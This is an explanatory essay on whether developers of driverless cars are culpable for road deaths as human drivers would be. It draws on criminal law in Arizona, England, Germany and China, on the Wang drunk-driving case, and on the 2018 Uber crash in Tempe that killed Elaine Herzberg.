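# Deaths caused by driverless cars: whether the developer is culpable as a human driver would be

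## When a driver is culpable for a death on the road

A driverless car's computer system does all the driving, and no human has to watch the road or take over. Far more cars have driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains the driver. People have died in crashes with automated cars, which raises the questions of whether a death caused by a machine differs morally from other road deaths, and whether the developer, the company that designs the driving system and decides to release it, is culpable as a human driver would be. Someone is culpable for an outcome if they deserve blame for it because of their own fault, so causing it is not enough.

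Both questions use the human driver as the standard, which is less consistent than it looks. Some drivers who kill go to prison for fifteen years, some pay a few hundred dollars, and many are never charged. So we need to examine the human case before considering driverless cars.

### What "responsible" can mean

When people say after a fatal crash that someone "was responsible", they may mean quite different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these meanings with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: being a cause, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For road deaths, it helps to split legal liability into owing compensation and deserving punishment, and to treat duties as part of what makes blame fair. The four resulting senses are having caused the death, deserving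 blame for it, owing compensation, and deserving punishment.

A driver can cause a death without being to blame for it. On the test that Porter and colleagues suggest, anything is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that sufficed for the outcome. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van is a cause of the death on this test, and so is whoever parked the van. A person is to blame only if there was also some fault in what they did.

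Compensation often depends on fault, but not always. An employer normally pays for harm an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did everything right. Many countries also apply strict liability, which is legal liability for harm without proof of fault, to the makers of defective products. Punishment usually requires the most fault. Phillip Morgan, a lawyer at the University of York, points out in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, written with McDermid and Porter, that a crime requires much more fault than a claim for damages does. A person who negligently kills someone can owe the family money without having committed a crime.

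### Degrees of fault

In Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the legislature's *13-105. Definitions* recognises four culpable states of mind: intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence, which is Arizona's name for gross negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice such a risk. In both cases, the conduct must be a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do. Ordinary negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is not one of the four.

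Under English law, a driver's culpability depends more on how they drove than on their state of mind. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, which prosecutors use to choose charges, defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Dangerous driving falls far below that standard, and its danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver.

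| Level of fault | Driving example | Arizona | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A driver steers at a person in order to kill | Criminal charge | Murder |
| Recklessness | A driver races a friend through a town centre, aware that someone may die | Criminal charge | Causing death by dangerous driving; manslaughter in the worst cases |
| Gross negligence | A driver reads text messages at speed and never notices the crossing ahead | Criminal charge | Causing death by dangerous driving; manslaughter in the worst cases |
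| Ordinary negligence | A driver looks down for a moment to tune the radio and drifts out of lane | Usually a civil claim, perhaps a traffic penalty | Causing death by careless driving |
| None | A child runs out in front of a slow, sober, attentive driver | No charge and no negligence claim | No charge and no negligence claim |

The two systems differ on ordinary negligence, where Morgan's general rule does not hold in England. The Crown Prosecution Service gives a moment's inattention over the radio as an example of careless driving, and if someone dies, the driver may have committed a crime. In *Will new rules for drivers in England prevent deaths on the road?*, Kyd (2026) counts five offences of causing death by driving, the most serious of which carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

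The English standard also makes no allowance for a driver's lack of skill. The cases that the Crown Prosecution Service cites as dangerous driving include one in which the driver mistook the accelerator for the brake. Few people would blame that driver as much as one who raced through a town centre, yet both could face the same charge. A conviction is therefore an unreliable guide to how much blame a driver deserves, and so is the absence of one in Arizona.

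The guidance is firm that a death does not by itself turn a collision into careless driving, or careless driving into dangerous driving. Prosecutors have to find the fault in the driving. This rule is morally sensible, and the same caution applies to driverless cars, where people may be more tempted to infer fault from a dreadful outcome.

For a civil claim, ordinary negligence is enough in both places. The claimant must show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the duty covers. In England, bereaved families who want compensation mostly have to make a civil claim, because the state scheme for victims of violent crime seldom covers road deaths. In *Forgotten victims*, a report for the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, Murray, Welland and Storry (2026) found the process long, stressful and expensive for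 the families they interviewed, though they spoke to only twelve people.

### How often drivers who kill face charges

Most of the statutes above allow severe treatment, but drivers are usually treated more mildly. According to Murray and colleagues, 1,579 people died on the roads of England and Wales in the year to June 2025, more than three times the number of homicide victims. In interviews with the Department for Transport, organisations that support people after crashes estimated that 25 to 30% of the collisions they deal with are criminal. This estimate is rough at best, because it is based on impressions from their caseloads rather than a count of prosecutions.

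For the United States, the better evidence comes from reporters who counted cases. State and federal agencies told Newsday that they do not track prosecutions of drivers who kill pedestrians or cyclists. For *No criminal charges for many drivers in crashes that kill pedestrians, bicyclists*, the newspaper therefore matched preliminary crash data for Long Island, New York, with the records of the two district attorneys. Drivers hit and killed at least 135 pedestrians and cyclists there in 2019 and 2020, and prosecutors brought cases against 20 drivers, about 15%. The share rose to around 30% when Newsday left out crashes in which road conditions or the victim's own mistake played a part. All but one of the 20 cases involved drink, drugs or leaving the scene. On these figures, a sober driver who killed someone through inattention and stayed at the scene was very unlikely to be prosecuted.

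Other places look similar. WJON's *Most Twin Cities Drivers Who Killed Pedestrians Not Charged* reported 95 pedestrian deaths around Minneapolis and St Paul between 2010 and 2014. Prosecutors charged 28 of the 92 drivers involved, most often with a misdemeanor such as speeding or careless driving. In New York City, police had identified the driver in ten pedestrian deaths from January 2025, and none of those drivers faced a homicide charge, according to Streetsblog's *What is a life worth in NYC?* (2026).

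Part of the gap between deaths and charges exists because some drivers did nothing wrong, since pedestrian or cyclist error contributed to 38% of the Long Island crashes. But many drivers who were at fault also went uncharged. KALW's *Bay Area drivers face few consequences in pedestrian deaths* (2013) covered an analysis of 434 deaths in the San Francisco Bay Area over five years. The driver was at fault in 238 of them, and most of those drivers never faced a charge.

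Prosecutors on Long Island attribute the low rate to the courts. New York's vehicular homicide statutes cover only drivers under the influence of drink or drugs. For other drivers, an informal "rule of two" requires prosecutors to prove two traffic violations or negligent acts to establish criminal negligence. William Kephart, a defence lawyer who spoke to Newsday, thinks this standard is about right and worries about criminalising ordinary people who misjudge a situation. Daniel Flanzig, who represents crash victims, thinks the word "accident" hides conduct that drivers could have avoided.

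English prosecutors have more offences to choose from, but they have tended to choose less serious charges. HMCPSI (2008), the prosecution service's official inspectorate, found a group of fatal cases in which prosecutors charged careless driving when dangerous driving was also a feasible charge. Kyd still lists the wrong choice of charge among the ways the system lets victims down.

None of this establishes how much blame drivers deserve. Prosecutors may decline to charge a driver because the evidence is thin, the legal standard is high, or the public tends to excuse drivers, since nearly everyone is one. Someone who thinks this leniency is wrong will not want to extend it to a company. But if a developer's fault resembles that of the driver who glanced at the radio, equal treatment in much of the United States means an insurance claim and perhaps a small fine. Anyone who wants the developer's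 managers imprisoned in such a case is asking for a harsher punishment than drivers get, and needs to justify the difference.

### What blame requires

Porter and colleagues propose conditions for blame that most accounts share in some form. The person must have been a cause of the harm. They must have had control, meaning they could practically have chosen not to cause it. They must have had enough knowledge to foresee the consequences, or reasonably been able to get it. And they must have fallen short of a duty or the ordinary standard of care.

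Negligence in German criminal law has closely similar requirements of control and knowledge, which *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) illustrates with two cases. A train driver who cannot stop in time for a child on the tracks is not negligent, because the driver lacks control. Nor is someone who touches a wire without any reason to suspect that it leads to a bomb, because that person lacks knowledge.

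People can blame a driver who had no control at the time of a crash if the driver's own earlier choices led to that loss of control. A driver asleep at the wheel controls nothing when the car leaves the road, but people still blame them for setting out when they knew they were exhausted. The Crown Prosecution Service lists driving while knowingly short of sleep as an example of dangerous driving. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for grounding blame for a harm in an earlier faulty choice that led to it. Much of the argument about machines depends on tracing, because anything a developer did wrong happened before the crash, sometimes years before. Tracing can also be applied to the absent-driver analogy, which compares a robot that kills with a car whose driver has left the controls.

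Knowledge is harder to judge, because a system that learns from data will make mistakes that nobody can predict one by one. Gless and colleagues would limit criminal liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures against the risk. They reject the argument that the maker is never at fault because the machine acted by itself. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are unpredictable, since that is the reason to keep the cage shut. They are also reluctant to hold the maker always at fault on the ground that it could foresee some harm, because self-driving cars may do a great deal of good. Other writers think that sometimes no one can fairly be blamed for what such a machine does, which they call a responsibility gap.

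The machine itself cannot be culpable. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot choose to act differently. Gless and colleagues add that a robot has no conscience and could not understand a punishment as a response to something it did.

### Who does the driving, and who else might be at fault

Control and knowledge depend on how a car divides the driving between human and machine. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) summarises the six levels defined by the engineering body SAE. At level 0 the human does everything. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver stays ready to take control at any time. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a human available to take over. At level 4 the car needs no human within set conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.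 "Driver assistance" covers levels 1 and 2, and "driverless" covers levels 4 and 5.

A supervised test car is hard to place among these cases. The developer intends the system to do all the driving but does not yet trust it, so it pays a test driver to watch the road and intervene. The test driver formally has control but may be able to exercise little of it. McDermid and Porter report that, according to experts they consulted, people can concentrate on pure monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most. They also describe an experiment in which Volvo told drivers that their automated car would not react to emergencies and that they must brake themselves. A third braked promptly, a third waited to see what the car would do, and a third never braked. McDermid and Porter draw on the principle that "ought implies can": if most people cannot do a task, it is doubtful that anyone should be held responsible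 for failing at it. The experiment is a single data point, as they say, and some drivers braked promptly, but it weakens the assumption that whoever sits behind the wheel has a driver's control.

As the human does less of the driving, more people away from the road may share the blame for a death. The developer decides how the system works, how much testing is enough and when to release it. It is a company, so a court can order it to pay, and in many countries can convict and fine it. Whether a company can deserve blame in its own right is contested; Porter and colleagues treat a company's blame as ultimately the blame of its members.

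Among those members, an engineer who builds one component usually controls a small part of the result and may know little about the rest. Porter and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. This is a poor excuse for an engineer who knows of a lethal defect and does not report it. Managers set budgets and deadlines and can overrule a warning, so they have more control over a release than most engineers do. In England a charge of corporate manslaughter depends on how senior managers organised the company's activities.

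The operator is the company that runs a fleet of driverless cars, and it may also be the developer. It maintains the cars and decides where and when they go out. An owner who buys a car for private use has narrower duties, mostly to keep it in repair and not to use it when it is plainly unsafe, unless the owner is also driving. A passenger in a driverless taxi, even one riding alone, has about as much control over it as a bus passenger has over the bus.

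## The Wang case: a car whose driver has left the seat

In September 2025, a drunk man surnamed Wang switched on his car's level 2 driver-assistance system in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The system checked for a hand on the wheel, so Wang had fitted an illegal device that imitates a driver's grip. The car drove on and stopped near his destination, blocking the road. According to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), passers-by found him asleep and called the police. Nobody was hurt.

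A court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to one month and 15 days in detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580). The Chinese offence differs from the English one of the same name because driving while drunk can be enough for a conviction even if it harms nobody.

On 13 February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published the case as one of five guiding cases on road safety crimes. Lower courts are to refer to guiding cases when they decide similar cases. The court had never set out how to determine criminal liability when a driver uses driver assistance, according to MLex's *China 'guiding case' sets criminal liability for intoxicated drivers using assisted driving* (2026).

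The court reasoned that a driver-assistance system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject", in the translation from The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. It added that the driver "is still the one who actually performs the driving tasks". Taken literally, the second statement is false of Wang, who was asleep outside the driver's seat. It makes better sense as a claim about duty. Wang took on the job of driving when he set off, the system was not built to take over that job, and he could not give it up by changing seats. The court held that a driver who uses an illegal device to evade monitoring bears full legal responsibility, even outside the driver's seat.

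Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that human drivers keep primary responsibility until cars achieve full autonomy, so the ruling leaves open who is responsible for a car that needs no driver. Chinese officials have mostly dealt with carmakers through regulation. A crash in March 2025 killed three college students and raised concerns about advertisements that present cars as self-driving. That August the government banned marketing terms such as "advanced smart driving".

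Two similar cases help to separate Wang's fault from his luck. In March, Internet Info Agency (2026), a trade news service, reported on a man surnamed Duan, who drove onto a motorway drunk, switched on driver assistance and fell asleep. His car travelled more than 100 kilometres before it stopped in a lane and caused a rear-end collision that injured several people. Duan received the same detention and fine as Wang, and the court also ordered him to pay compensation. In June, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on a driver surnamed Qiu, who believed that driver assistance would get him home safely after an evening of drinking. He fell asleep on a downhill stretch of expressway, and the system stopped the car when he did not respond.

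Two matching sentences are too few to establish a practice, but they make sense if the courts were punishing the decision to set off in that state. Wang's decision was worse than Qiu's in one respect. Qiu was wrong about what his car could do, whereas Wang had to bypass a safeguard to leave his seat, so he can hardly have thought that the car needed no supervision.

### Cruise control and a stroke at the wheel

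Drivers have blamed their cars before. In 1969 police stopped Milton Packin for speeding on a New Jersey highway, and in State v. Packin he appealed against the ticket, arguing that his cruise control was at fault. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* quotes the judge's reply that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device "is 'driving' the vehicle" and is no less responsible for its operation.

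This was an easy case, because Packin had switched the device on and chosen the speed. Max Tauschhuber, a researcher at a centre for robot law in Würzburg, Germany, gives a less obvious example in Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?*. A driver starts a parking assistant, but its sensors are dirty, and the car injures a child playing nearby. The driver might argue that the system is meant to free people from paying attention. Tauschhuber answers that a driver who thinks ahead would allow for dirt and for children, so using the system does not rule out negligence.

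Packin's case may be relevant to people other than drivers. If the driver is the person who switches a device on and sets its speed, nobody inside a driverless taxi is the driver. The passenger only picks a destination, the operator sends the car out, and the developer's software sets the speed.

In a 2012 crash in Germany, the driver did nothing wrong and driver assistance made the outcome worse. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer who directs the Würzburg centre, often presents it as the Aschaffenburg case. As Tauschhuber retells it, a man was driving into the town of Alzenau, near Aschaffenburg, when he had a stroke. He lost consciousness but kept hold of the wheel and pulled it to the right. The car would have gone into some bushes and probably stopped there without hurting anyone, but its lane-keeping assistant steered it back onto the road. It continued into the town at high speed and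 killed a young woman and her child.

This account is second-hand, and the part about the bushes is a reconstruction of what would have happened. Tauschhuber says no wrongdoing by the driver can be established, because nobody could have foreseen the stroke. He does not report any decision by prosecutors about the manufacturer, so the case is useful for testing arguments about manufacturers but is not a precedent for convicting or clearing one. Compensation is simpler, because German law can hold someone strictly liable for bringing a hazard such as a car onto the road.

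Hilgendorf's general approach suggests how an argument about the manufacturer would go. In a 2015 lecture, printed in that year's proceedings of the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a German traffic law conference, he says that a duty of care arises where harm is possible and avoidable, and that the idea of permissible risk limits this duty. The University of Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a briefing on criminal product liability, explains that, under this idea, selling a risky product is not negligent if its benefits are so great that society tolerates the possible harm. How safe the product must be depends on what a careful manufacturer would have decided after weighing the risks to users against the cost of more safety.

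The manufacturer could argue that lane-keeping protects many people whose drivers drift out of lane, and that a stroke at the wrong moment is rare. But the mother and child bore a risk from a product that someone else had chosen, and a test that counts only risks to users leaves them out. Drivers also fall asleep or unconscious often enough for an engineer to plan for it, as the designers of Qiu's car evidently did. A similar feature might have saved two lives in Alzenau. Whether the manufacturer was at fault for leaving it out depends on what a careful company could have foreseen and built by 2012. The Würzburg briefing warns against overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known.

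### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Wang and the German driver were both unconscious while a machine steered. Most people would blame only Wang, and tracing explains why.

Like the exhausted driver who sets out anyway, Wang made an earlier choice that led to his loss of control. A person is to blame for the harm that follows from such a choice only if the choice was faulty when made and the person could have foreseen that kind of harm, though not necessarily its details. The harm must also come from the risk that made the choice faulty. Gless and colleagues give an example that fails this last condition. A careless driver injures someone, who then dies because an arsonist sets fire to the hospital. German doctrine would probably not attribute that death to the driver, even though the victim was in the hospital only because of the crash.

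Wang's conduct meets these conditions. He was awake when he decided to drink, fit the device and change seats, and anyone can foresee that an unsupervised car may hit somebody. The German driver's conduct does not meet them, because he had no reason to expect a stroke when he set off. The result would be different if a doctor had told him he was unfit to drive.

Tracing also avoids the question of whether Wang was still driving. In a footnote to his lecture, Hilgendorf doubts whether a heavily drunk person who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still "driving" under the German drink-driving offence. The Chinese court avoided this problem by treating Wang as the driver throughout. Someone who relies on tracing can accept that Wang had stopped driving and still blame him, because his fault was complete before he fell asleep.

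A harder question is how much blame someone can deserve for an earlier choice. Wang's decision would have been just as reckless if the car had killed a family on the way. Some people think he would then have deserved more blame, while others think he would have deserved the same blame but been responsible for more. Duan's sentence fits the second view, at least as far as punishment goes. This disagreement matters for developers because a single decision to release a system puts thousands of cars on the road, and luck largely determines which of them are involved in a death.

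### The absent-driver analogy

People who think the developer of a driverless car is culpable when it kills someone may reason from cases like Wang's. The absent-driver analogy can be set out as an argument:

1. Whoever sets a dangerous vehicle moving with nobody in control of it is culpable for what it does.
2. A robot, such as a driverless car, is a dangerous vehicle with nobody in control of it.
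3. So the developer of the robot is culpable for what it does.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the developer sets the car moving. With a driverless taxi, the passenger who orders the ride or the operator who dispatches the car could be the one who does that. But neither of them decided how the car drives or that it was ready to drive alone. If anyone did the equivalent of Wang leaving his seat, it was the developer, by releasing the system.

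Some Chinese lawyers want the law to say something similar. In *自动驾驶汽车法律规制中"驾驶人"概念的重塑* (2025), an article on redefining the "driver", Guo Xuanchen proposes that an organisation as well as a human being could count as one. A human driver would have to stay fit to take over and do so when necessary, while an organisation would have to keep the automated system working properly. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, an article on the criminal responsibility of producers, Pi Yong argues that it is hard to convict anyone under existing Chinese offences when a car driving itself causes a crash. He would make producers responsible for safety both when they build the cars and while the cars are in use, and in serious cases he would make it a crime to refuse to carry out these duties. China is revising its Road Traffic Safety Law, and the draft has a chapter on automated driving, as Newly Possible's *Guide to Provisions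 Relevant to Automated Driving* shows.

These proposals concern what the law should demand of companies. The moral question is whether a developer that releases a driverless car deserves the same blame as an absent driver, and considering three cars helps to answer it.

### A rolling car, Wang's car and a good driverless car

A driver who parks at the top of a hill, leaves the handbrake off and walks away is clearly culpable if the car rolls into a pedestrian. Nobody was controlling the car, the danger was obvious, and preventing it would have taken a second. But if the driver set a well-maintained handbrake and it snapped without warning, the driver did nothing wrong, even though a dangerous vehicle was again moving with nobody in control because of where the driver left it. The first premise of the analogy is therefore too broad. The person who leaves the car is culpable only if they also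 failed to take reasonable precautions.

Unlike the car in the analogy, Wang's had a machine steering it, and it got him close to where he was going. This does not excuse him, because the system was designed to work with a human who would catch its mistakes, and he left the driver's seat. If the car had killed someone, the analogy would still have held, and Wang would have been culpable for the death.

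The developer of Wang's system might also have been partly to blame. If gadgets that pass for a driver's hand are on sale, a developer can predict that some drivers will buy them. The German conference's working group on automated driving recommended technical measures against foreseeable and dangerous misuse. A developer that knew about such gadgets and did nothing would share the fault, and a court can divide it, as a jury did between a Tesla driver and Tesla. Chinese law may allow for this too. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, an article on criminal liability for crashes with driver assistance, argues that a defect in the system could make a manufacturer guilty of negligently causing death, though not of the separate traffic offence that applies to drivers. It argues for narrowing the manufacturer's criminal liability when the driver is also at fault.

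Putting full responsibility on the driver also affects how companies design cars. Quartz warned that if only one side can be responsible, designers have an incentive to leave the driver just enough control for courts to blame the driver every time. This hardly matters for Wang, who deliberately stopped supervising the car, but it matters more for a sober driver who tried to supervise it and failed.

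The third car is driverless and drives better than most people. Suppose that human drivers kill ten people per billion miles and that this car kills two. If it replaces a billion miles of human driving, eight fewer people die on average. The developer can also calculate that its cars have about an 86% chance of killing at least one person over that distance.

That probability is almost certainly far higher than the chance that Wang's one journey would kill somebody. If being able to foresee a death were enough for culpability, the developer would be more culpable than Wang, which is hard to believe. Gless and colleagues point out that companies that make and sell ordinary cars also know that people will die on the roads, as 3,377 did in Germany in 2014, mostly through human failure. Wang imposed a large risk per mile for his own convenience, when he could have taken a taxi, whereas the developer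 replaces a larger risk with a smaller one.

### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The analogy holds in some respects. Releasing a driverless car is a choice, and the people who make it are awake, sober and have months to think, so they have far more opportunity to get it right than a driver who glances at the radio. They can also foresee that the car will sometimes fail, and in some cases how. Gless and colleagues give the example of a producer who could have known, with proper diligence, that a car's brakes are unreliable in bad weather. Selling the car anyway breaches the producer's duty of care. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its software fails to recognise pedestrians in the rain is in much the same position as the driver who left the handbrake off.

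Gless and colleagues reject the excuse that the machine acted by itself. They also consider whether a robot's action could break the link between its maker and the harm, as the arsonist's did in the hospital case. They oppose a general rule that it does, partly because what looks like the car's own decision may result from careless programming, and partly because such a rule would leave the victim with nobody to hold responsible.

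But Wang had the job of watching the road and abandoned it. No one at a developer has that job, because a driverless car is designed so that no human needs to do it. A critic who blames the developer therefore has to identify some other duty that it failed to meet. Guo's proposal would supply one by requiring a company that counts as a driver to keep its system working properly.

The phrase "nobody in control" is also ambiguous. When people condemn the owner of the rolling car, they are thinking of a vehicle that nothing competent controls. When they say that nobody controls a driverless car, they usually mean that no human does, and a good driverless car may still be under competent control. The argument is valid only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises. But if it means "no human", setting such a vehicle moving is not obviously wrong, and if it means "nothing competent",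 a good driverless car does not fit the description.

A car owner who hires a chauffeur also gives up the controls. If the chauffeur carelessly runs someone over, people blame the chauffeur, and they blame the owner only for something the owner did wrong, such as hiring a known drunk. The owner may have to pay for the harm as the chauffeur's employer, but this liability doesn't require the owner to be at fault.

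The comparison breaks down because a machine cannot be blamed as a chauffeur can. Blame does not have to fall on someone, so the chauffeur's share need not pass to the developer, as a supporter of the analogy might argue it should. If the developer chose and checked its "chauffeur" carefully, it is not at fault merely because the machine cannot deserve blame, though that may be a good reason to make the developer pay compensation.

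### Showing competence before release

Supporters of the analogy can reasonably reply that the developer must show that the car is competent before releasing it. Wang's system nearly got him home, but he was still wrong to risk other people's lives on it, because he had no good reason to think that it could manage alone. In the same way, a developer that releases a barely tested car is at fault even if the car later proves to be excellent. On this view, a developer is in the position of the absent driver only if it lacks good evidence that the car is competent.

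German product law already requires something like this. According to Gless and colleagues, a producer must make sure before a sale that the product meets current scientific and technical standards and has been adequately tested for safety. After the sale, it must monitor complaints and, if necessary, warn customers or recall the product. They apply this to a new self-driving car that malfunctions now and then for unknown reasons. If reprogramming does not solve the problem, the producer has to take the car off the market. A producer that fails to do so could be guilty of negligent or even intentional homicide if the car then kills someone. A company that ignores reports of dangerous behaviour by its cars has abandoned its duties, much as Wang abandoned his when he left the driver's seat.

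When a producer meets these standards, Gless and colleagues would treat the remaining risk as one that society has accepted. They think the public has not yet accepted robots as a normal risk of life, like falling trees, but that this could change. They wrote in 2016, and the change is more plausible now in cities where driverless taxis are ordinary traffic. Hilgendorf thinks courts will demand less care from drivers only after automated cars have run for a long time with few errors, and says something similar happened with lifts.

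A long safety record is hard to get before release. If a driverless car caused one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, it would still have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without killing anyone. So a developer that relied on deaths alone would need about 300 million miles without one to be reasonably confident that its car is safer than human drivers. Simulations, test tracks and minor crashes provide evidence much sooner, but none of them fully reproduces public roads.

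A developer therefore cannot fully prove that its cars are safe before they drive on public roads. It can introduce them in stages, starting where mistakes are least dangerous, and pay someone to sit behind the wheel and intervene. Relying on that person is a reasonable precaution only if they can keep watching the road, and the developer is responsible for their working conditions.

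## The Uber crash: a test driver convicted, a company not charged

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's self-driving division had equipped the car, a Volvo XC90, to do all the driving on a mapped route. The company relied on the test driver at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk.

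The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had the car's data, video from inside and outside the car, and Vasquez's phone records. US law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil claims for damages. The NTSB names a "probable cause" to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame, so its factual findings matter more than that conclusion for judging culpability.

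### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where the object would go from its class and its earlier positions. But whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It also did not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross the road.

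| Seconds before impact | How the system classed Herzberg | What the car and the test driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car is doing 44 mph, about 350 feet away |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | The car comes out of a bend, 243 feet away |
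| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | No reaction |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | It is too late to steer around; the system holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
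| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking towards the car's lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, but an unidentified object moving steadily into the road is reason enough to slow down. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit her.

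The one-second delay was deliberate. If avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the system waited while it checked for a false alarm or the test driver took over, but it didn't alert the driver during that second. If the danger was still there, the system braked firmly only when this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

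Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where Herzberg later died. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet, on which test drivers logged events, but its records showed that she had last touched it about 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

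Herzberg also made a mistake by crossing in front of an approaching car, which was against Arizona law. The level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly suggested impairment. The central reservation had signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but it also had a brick path that looked like a place to walk. The city removed the path after the crash. Her mistake may reduce what others owe for her death, but it hardly excuses a developer, because people who cross in the wrong place are an ordinary part of city traffic.

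### What Uber had chosen before the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of test drivers, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. It traced all of these to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

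As sold, the Volvo could warn its driver about pedestrians and brake for them automatically. Uber switched these functions off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with its functions switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British car-safety tester, got a similar result with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

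Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then removed the second person so that it could run more cars, and had the test driver log events on a tablet. This left nobody in the car to notice if the driver looked at a phone, and the driver's job now required looking away from the road occasionally.

Uber banned test drivers from using phones, and each car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 test drivers breaking the phone rule, of whom they dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and won a performance award.

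The division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety but had no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test or submit a plan, so no regulator questioned these arrangements. The NTSB counted the state's weak oversight as another contributing factor.

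Before Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that chimes when the test driver looks away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and created a safety department. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so it could leave the Volvo's emergency braking on. None of these precautions needed a new invention, though hindsight makes them look more obvious than they were.

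### The charges

Prosecutors decided about the company first. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on what the law firm Jones Day (2019) describes as a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to nearby Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney returned the case with a short letter, in which she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

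Polk's finding covers only the corporation. She did not say whether a manager or engineer might have committed a crime, and prosecutors never charged one. She wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Investigators had already disclosed that the car's automated braking was off, as Fortune (2019) reported, but Polk may not have known about the 18 test drivers with phones. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil court examined its conduct towards Herzberg either. In 2020 the company announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

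Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported this outcome, and MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023) summarises the county attorney's official statement announcing it. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes her probation, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

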